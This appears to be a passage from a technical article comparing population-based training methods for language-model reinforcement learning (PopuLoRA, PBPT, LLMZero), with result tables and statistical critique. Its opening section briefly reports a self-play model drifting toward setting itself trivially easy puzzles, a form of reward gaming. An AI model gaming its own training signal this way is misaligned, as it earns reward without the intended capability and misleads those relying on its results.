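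### Teachers and students

*PopuLoRA*, released in May 2026, uses a population to write the training problems. It builds on Absolute Zero Reasoner, in which one model invents small programming puzzles and then solves them. A model that does both can drift towards inventing puzzles it finds easy. By step 100 of the paper's baseline run, some puzzles were as trivial as multiplying a number by three.

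PopuLoRA separates the two roles. Teachers write problems and students solve them, and each is an adapter on the same frozen model with 7 billion weights. If the student solves a share $\rho$ of its attempts at a valid problem, the teacher's reward is

$$R_{\text{teacher}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \rho = 0 \\ 1 - \rho & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The teacher loses a point for an invalid problem. It gets 0.875 points for a problem the student solves once in eight attempts, and none for a problem the student always or never solves. The teacher therefore does best with problems that are very hard but still possible.

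The main experiment had four teachers and four students. A matchmaking program favoured pairs with similar ratings, and every ten steps it replaced the lowest-rated teacher and student with children of better-rated ones. Each child was either a copy of one parent with random changes to its weights or a mixture of two parents. All adapters kept the same learning rate and other settings throughout, so PopuLoRA mutates weights where PBT would mutate hyperparameters.

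The table gives average accuracy on three programming tests and seven maths tests, using the students' scores where there are separate roles:

| Training | Programming | Maths | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model in both roles | 54.5% | 37.1% | 42.3% |
| One teacher, one student | 57.1% | 40.4% | 45.4% |
| Four of each | 58.9% | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| Eight of each, half as many steps | 56.8% | 36.4% | 42.5% |

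A single teacher and student did as well overall as four of each, so most of the gain seems to come from separating the roles. The larger population did clearly better only on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, where its students scored 27.4% and the single student scored 17.3%. No run trained four of each without replacing any of them, so it is unclear whether evolution contributed to this difference.

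*PopuLoRA* matches compute per adapter, not in total. Together, the eight adapters made eight times as many attempts and updates as the baseline. Because they shared the frozen model, they took only 80 hours on the same machine, compared with 61 for the baseline. The main text reports that the population beat the baseline on every test, but the appendix gives different figures, in which the baseline is ahead on two of the ten tests.

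### How PBPT compares its members

In PBPT, all members train on the same tasks, as in the original algorithm. They coordinate through a shared folder, much as in DexPBT.

To make the comparison fair, every member has a clock that counts only the time its job has been running. When member $i$ finishes a validation test at time $t_i$ on its clock, it takes from each peer the latest result recorded at or before $t_i$ on that peer's clock. For example, if a member has run for 20 hours and a peer for 30, the member uses the peer's result from around hour 20, when both had used the same compute. A donor's checkpoint must meet the same time limit, and a member that copies one keeps its own clock, so no lineage gets extra training time by moving between machines.

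Only members in the bottom quarter can change, which means two out of eight. What happens to them depends on their distance from the best score and on two thresholds:

$$\tau_{\text{replace}} = \max(s,\; 0.05\,b), \qquad \tau_{\text{perturb}} = \max(0.1\,s,\; 0.02\,b)$$

where $b$ is the best score and $s$ the standard deviation of the scores. Here is an invented example with eight scores:

| Members | Score | Distance from best | Action |
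|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 76% | 0 | Continue |
| Next five | 74–75% | 1–2 points | Continue |
| Seventh | 73% | 3 points | Change some of its own settings |
| Eighth | 70% | 6 points | Copy a better member |

The replacement threshold is 5% of 76, or 3.8 points, and the perturbation threshold is 2%, or about 1.5 points. In the 2017 algorithm, a member's settings changed only after it had copied another member. PBPT's milder option preserves variety because a member that is slightly behind keeps its own weights.

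Replacement works as follows:

1. Draw a donor at random from the current top three and up to ten older checkpoints that scored at least as high as the current best.
2. Copy the donor's weights and optimiser state.
3. For each hyperparameter, keep the member's old value or take the donor's, with equal chances. This mixing is called crossover.
4. Mutate the result.

In the main experiments, each setting had a 20% chance of mutating. To change a setting, the program multiplied or divided a number by a random factor between 1.1 and 1.5, flipped an on/off setting, or replaced a choice from a list with a different one. One such choice was the training rule, which could be RLOO or GSPO. RLOO makes a single update from each batch of fresh attempts, while GSPO can reuse a batch for several updates but limits how far they move the model. The search also covered the learning rate, the number of attempts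 per problem and, on Enigmata, how often each of 35 kinds of puzzle appeared in training.

### Eight members against eight independent runs

Xu and colleagues compared eight PBPT members with eight independent runs on four benchmarks. Enigmata consists of logic puzzles, and Nemotron mixes maths, science questions, programming and instruction following. In Gaia2 and AppWorld, the model acts as a personal assistant using simulated apps. They used Qwen3.5-9B (about 9 billion weights) for Gaia2 and Qwen3.5-4B (about 4 billion) for the other benchmarks. Runs lasted 90 hours on Gaia2 and 66 hours on the others, so each method used 2,880 GPU-hours on Gaia2 and $8 \times 4 \times 66 = 2{,}112$ on each of the others.

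On Enigmata, they started once from settings they had tuned by hand and once from deliberately poor ones, such as a learning rate twice as high. They also tested PBPT without mutation, so that members only copied one another. The scores are test accuracies averaged over the last fifth of training, and "best member" means the one with the highest validation score:

| Method | Tuned start, average | Tuned start, best member | Poor start, average | Poor start, best member |
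|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 75.40% | 78.00% | 40.87% | 45.86% |
| PBPT without mutation | 77.73% | 77.76% | 70.07% | 70.47% |
| PBPT | 77.59% | 78.12% | 76.40% | 76.74% |

When training started from tuned settings, PBPT raised the population's average score by 2.2 points but the best member's score by only 0.1. Someone who needs one model would have done about as well by training eight independently and keeping the best. Mutation made no difference, which is unsurprising when the starting settings are already good.

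From the poor start, PBPT's advantage is 36 points, and copying alone provides 29 of them. Copying helps even though every member has the same bad settings, because a member that deteriorates can go back to a good older checkpoint. The independent runs improved at first and then deteriorated. But an engineer could keep the best checkpoint from each independent run, and the 40.87% understates what she would get that way because it is an average over the end of training.

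PBPT also had a higher average on the other three benchmarks. On Nemotron with the 9-billion-parameter model, PBPT averaged 63.8% and independent runs averaged 55.0%. Their best members scored 64.1% and 59.4%, respectively.

On Enigmata, PBPT's learning rate rose early in training and fell later, while the number of attempts per problem tended to grow. Training therefore favoured quick, noisy updates at first and slower, more accurate ones later. Both training rules survived in the population to the end.

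### Which parts of PBPT matter

Further experiments on Nemotron and AppWorld removed parts of the method. All of them used the smaller model and the same 66 hours per learner:

| Method | Nemotron, average | Nemotron, best member | AppWorld normal test, average | AppWorld harder test, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 49.28% | 56.81% | 76.99% | 56.83% |
| Varied starting settings, no later changes | 45.89% | 60.01% | 75.61% | 52.69% |
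| Mutation without copying | 52.19% | 57.00% | 77.77% | 56.53% |
| PBPT with fixed evaluation settings | 58.60% | 59.41% | 82.77% | 60.33% |
| PBPT | 60.57% | 62.03% | 84.73% | 63.18% |
| PBPT, repeated with another seed | 59.76% | 60.06% | – | – |

The second row is a random search close to the hand-tuned settings, much like the baseline in the 2017 game experiments. Its average on Nemotron is almost 15 points below PBPT's, but its best member scored 60.01%, about the same as the best member of the repeated PBPT run. So on Nemotron too, PBPT mainly raised the scores of the weaker members.

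On AppWorld's normal test, however, PBPT's best member scored 86.90%, compared with 78.47% for the best independent run. On the harder test, the independent run scored higher, with 68.35% to PBPT's 64.24%.

Mutation without copying gained three points on Nemotron and almost nothing on AppWorld. This agrees with the selection-only results on Enigmata, where copying also produced most of the gain.

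Xu and colleagues also tested whether PBPT had simply found better settings. They combined the population's final settings on Nemotron into one configuration, using the median for numbers and a majority vote for on/off choices, and trained eight new models with it from the start. These models did better than those with the hand-tuned settings but worse than those trained with PBPT. As with the similar test in 2017, the final settings may not suit the beginning of training. It is also possible that no member ever used the combined configuration, so settings that worked well separately may not work well together.

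Doubling the Enigmata population to 16 raised the highest test score that any member reached at any time from 79.36% to 80.96%. The larger population used twice the compute, and each size was run only once.

### How much of the ranking is luck

PBPT chose among Enigmata members with only 229 validation problems. For a model that solves 76% of such problems, with one attempt at each, the standard error is

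$$\sqrt{\frac{0.76 \times 0.24}{229}} = 0.028$$

or 2.8 percentage points. The highest of eight draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. If all eight members were equally good, the apparent best would therefore look about 4 points better than it was.

In fact Xu and colleagues made two attempts per validation problem, which reduces the error. How much depends on the problems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides the variance of a score into two parts:

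$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\Big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of problems, $x$ is the model's chance of solving a given problem, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single attempt at it, and $K$ is the number of attempts. More attempts reduce only the second part.

All PBPT members face the same problems, though. If two members have the same chance on every problem, an unusually hard set lowers both scores equally, so the first part cancels when PBPT compares them. Only luck in the attempts remains. In Miller's example, where the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this luck accounts for two-thirds of the variance of a single-attempt score. Applying the same share to Enigmata gives the last row of this table:

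| Assumption | Standard error | How much too good the best of eight looks |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, all problems equally hard | 2.8 points | 4.0 points |
| Two attempts, all problems equally hard | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
| Two attempts, luck is two-thirds of the variance | 1.6 points | 2.3 points |

Among eight equally good members, the worst scores too low by as much as the best scores too high, so the gap between them would average 4.6 to 5.7 points with two attempts. PBPT's replacement threshold at that level is about 3.8 points. The threshold's other term, the standard deviation, never prevents the lowest member from being replaced, because it cannot be much more than half the gap between best and worst. PBPT would therefore often replace a member even when all the members were equally good.

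Such a mistake does little harm, since the member swaps one good network for another and the population loses some variety. A mediocre checkpoint with a lucky score can do more damage, because it stays in the shared folder as a possible donor until some member beats its score, and PBPT does not retest it first. Retesting donors on new problems would reduce this risk.

AppWorld is even noisier, with only 55 validation tasks. Even after averaging over the last fifth of training, the PBPT member with the lowest validation score scored 67.15% on the harder test, compared with 64.24% for the member with the highest validation score.

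The results in the tables avoid the worst of this bias, because they come from separate test problems and average many evaluations.

### How far the results reach

The members of a PBPT population copy one another, so a population counts as one observation, whereas the eight independent runs count as eight. The small spread between members, 0.6 points on Nemotron with the larger model, therefore does not show that another population would reach the same score. Xu and colleagues repeated a full population only once, on Nemotron with the smaller model. The two averages differed by 0.8 points, which is small compared with the lead of about 11 points over independent runs. They did not repeat a population to check the 2.2-point lead on Enigmata from tuned settings.

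PBPT could also change the test settings, while the independent runs kept theirs fixed. One of these settings was the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. In an example from Miller, reducing the temperature to zero raises the average score from 2/3 to 3/4 without changing the weights, because the model then always gives its most likely answer, which is right on most of the questions.

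With fixed evaluation settings, PBPT's average fell by about two points on Nemotron and AppWorld's normal test, and by almost three on AppWorld's harder test. The repeated run suggests that part of this drop is due to chance, and PBPT still clearly beat the independent runs. But nobody ran this check on Enigmata, where a loss of two points would remove nearly all of the lead from tuned settings.

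A more important omission is that Xu and colleagues do not report a single run with the whole budget. Each learner had 264 GPU-hours, while the population had 2,112. A team that wants one good model could instead give all 32 processors to one run, or train it for eight times as long, saving its best checkpoints and restarting if training collapsed. Without such a run, the results support PBPT over eight separate runs but not over one large run.

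The 2,112 GPU-hours do not include the trial runs used to hand-tune the starting settings, so the whole experiment used more compute than that. The comparison is still fair because both methods started from these settings. If PBPT can reliably recover from a poor start, it might save some of this tuning. The poor-start experiment on Enigmata supports this, but it used only one population.

Greedy selection could be another problem. After a change, a PBPT member can change again once 40 minutes (about 1% of a 66-hour run) and, on most benchmarks, two more training steps have passed. In earlier work on simulated robots, frequent comparisons made PBT worse in long runs. The learning rate on Enigmata rose before it fell, so it did not collapse immediately, but there were no runs with longer intervals to compare.

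All the models were small by current standards, and every member trained a low-rank adapter, which takes few resources to copy. PBPT has not been tested on populations of much larger models that train all their weights.

### Letting a language model make the decisions

PBPT's mutation rules use only a run's score. An engineer would also look at the training curves and might notice, for example, that a model's answers had become much longer without becoming more accurate. Xu and colleagues tried replacing the fixed rules with a language-model agent that chose which members to copy and what to change. The system was fragile in these preliminary trials, for which they give no scores. Its behaviour depended heavily on the instructions, which agent they used and how they described the possible changes.

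Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMZero*, report better results with a search without a population. Their system builds a tree of training stages. After each stage, an agent reads the measurements and plots, picks a saved checkpoint and proposes settings for the next stage. Another agent checks running jobs every 15 minutes and stops those that look unlikely to beat the best so far; it stopped 62% of jobs.

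In a chemistry task, the agent detected a 16-fold jump in a measure of the model's divergence from a reference model, while the model's answers got longer and validation accuracy stayed flat. The agent raised the penalty on this divergence fivefold, and accuracy improved in the next stage. PBPT could find the same change only through random mutation, and only if its search included that setting.

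LLMZero beat random search and grid search on all four tasks. On questions about biology papers, it scored 42.6%, against 39.0% for grid search and 40.2% for a general-purpose coding agent that planned its own experiments. These leads are small given that each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points with 500 test questions, but LLMZero was also ahead on the other three tasks. Model calls across the experiments cost $3,545 for the general-purpose agent and $48 for LLMZero.

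LLMZero's agent works within a fixed procedure and has human-written explanations of the training measurements. This may be why it was more dependable than the agents in the PBPT trials, though the two systems differ in too many ways to be sure.

Both methods produced schedules with more attempts per problem late in training. Fang and colleagues found that the number of attempts per problem and the permitted answer length only increased from stage to stage, while the learning rate mostly went up and down. The agent may have learned part of this pattern from published training recipes, many of which lengthen answers in steps. But PBPT also arrived at more attempts per problem through random mutations, which don't draw on published recipes.
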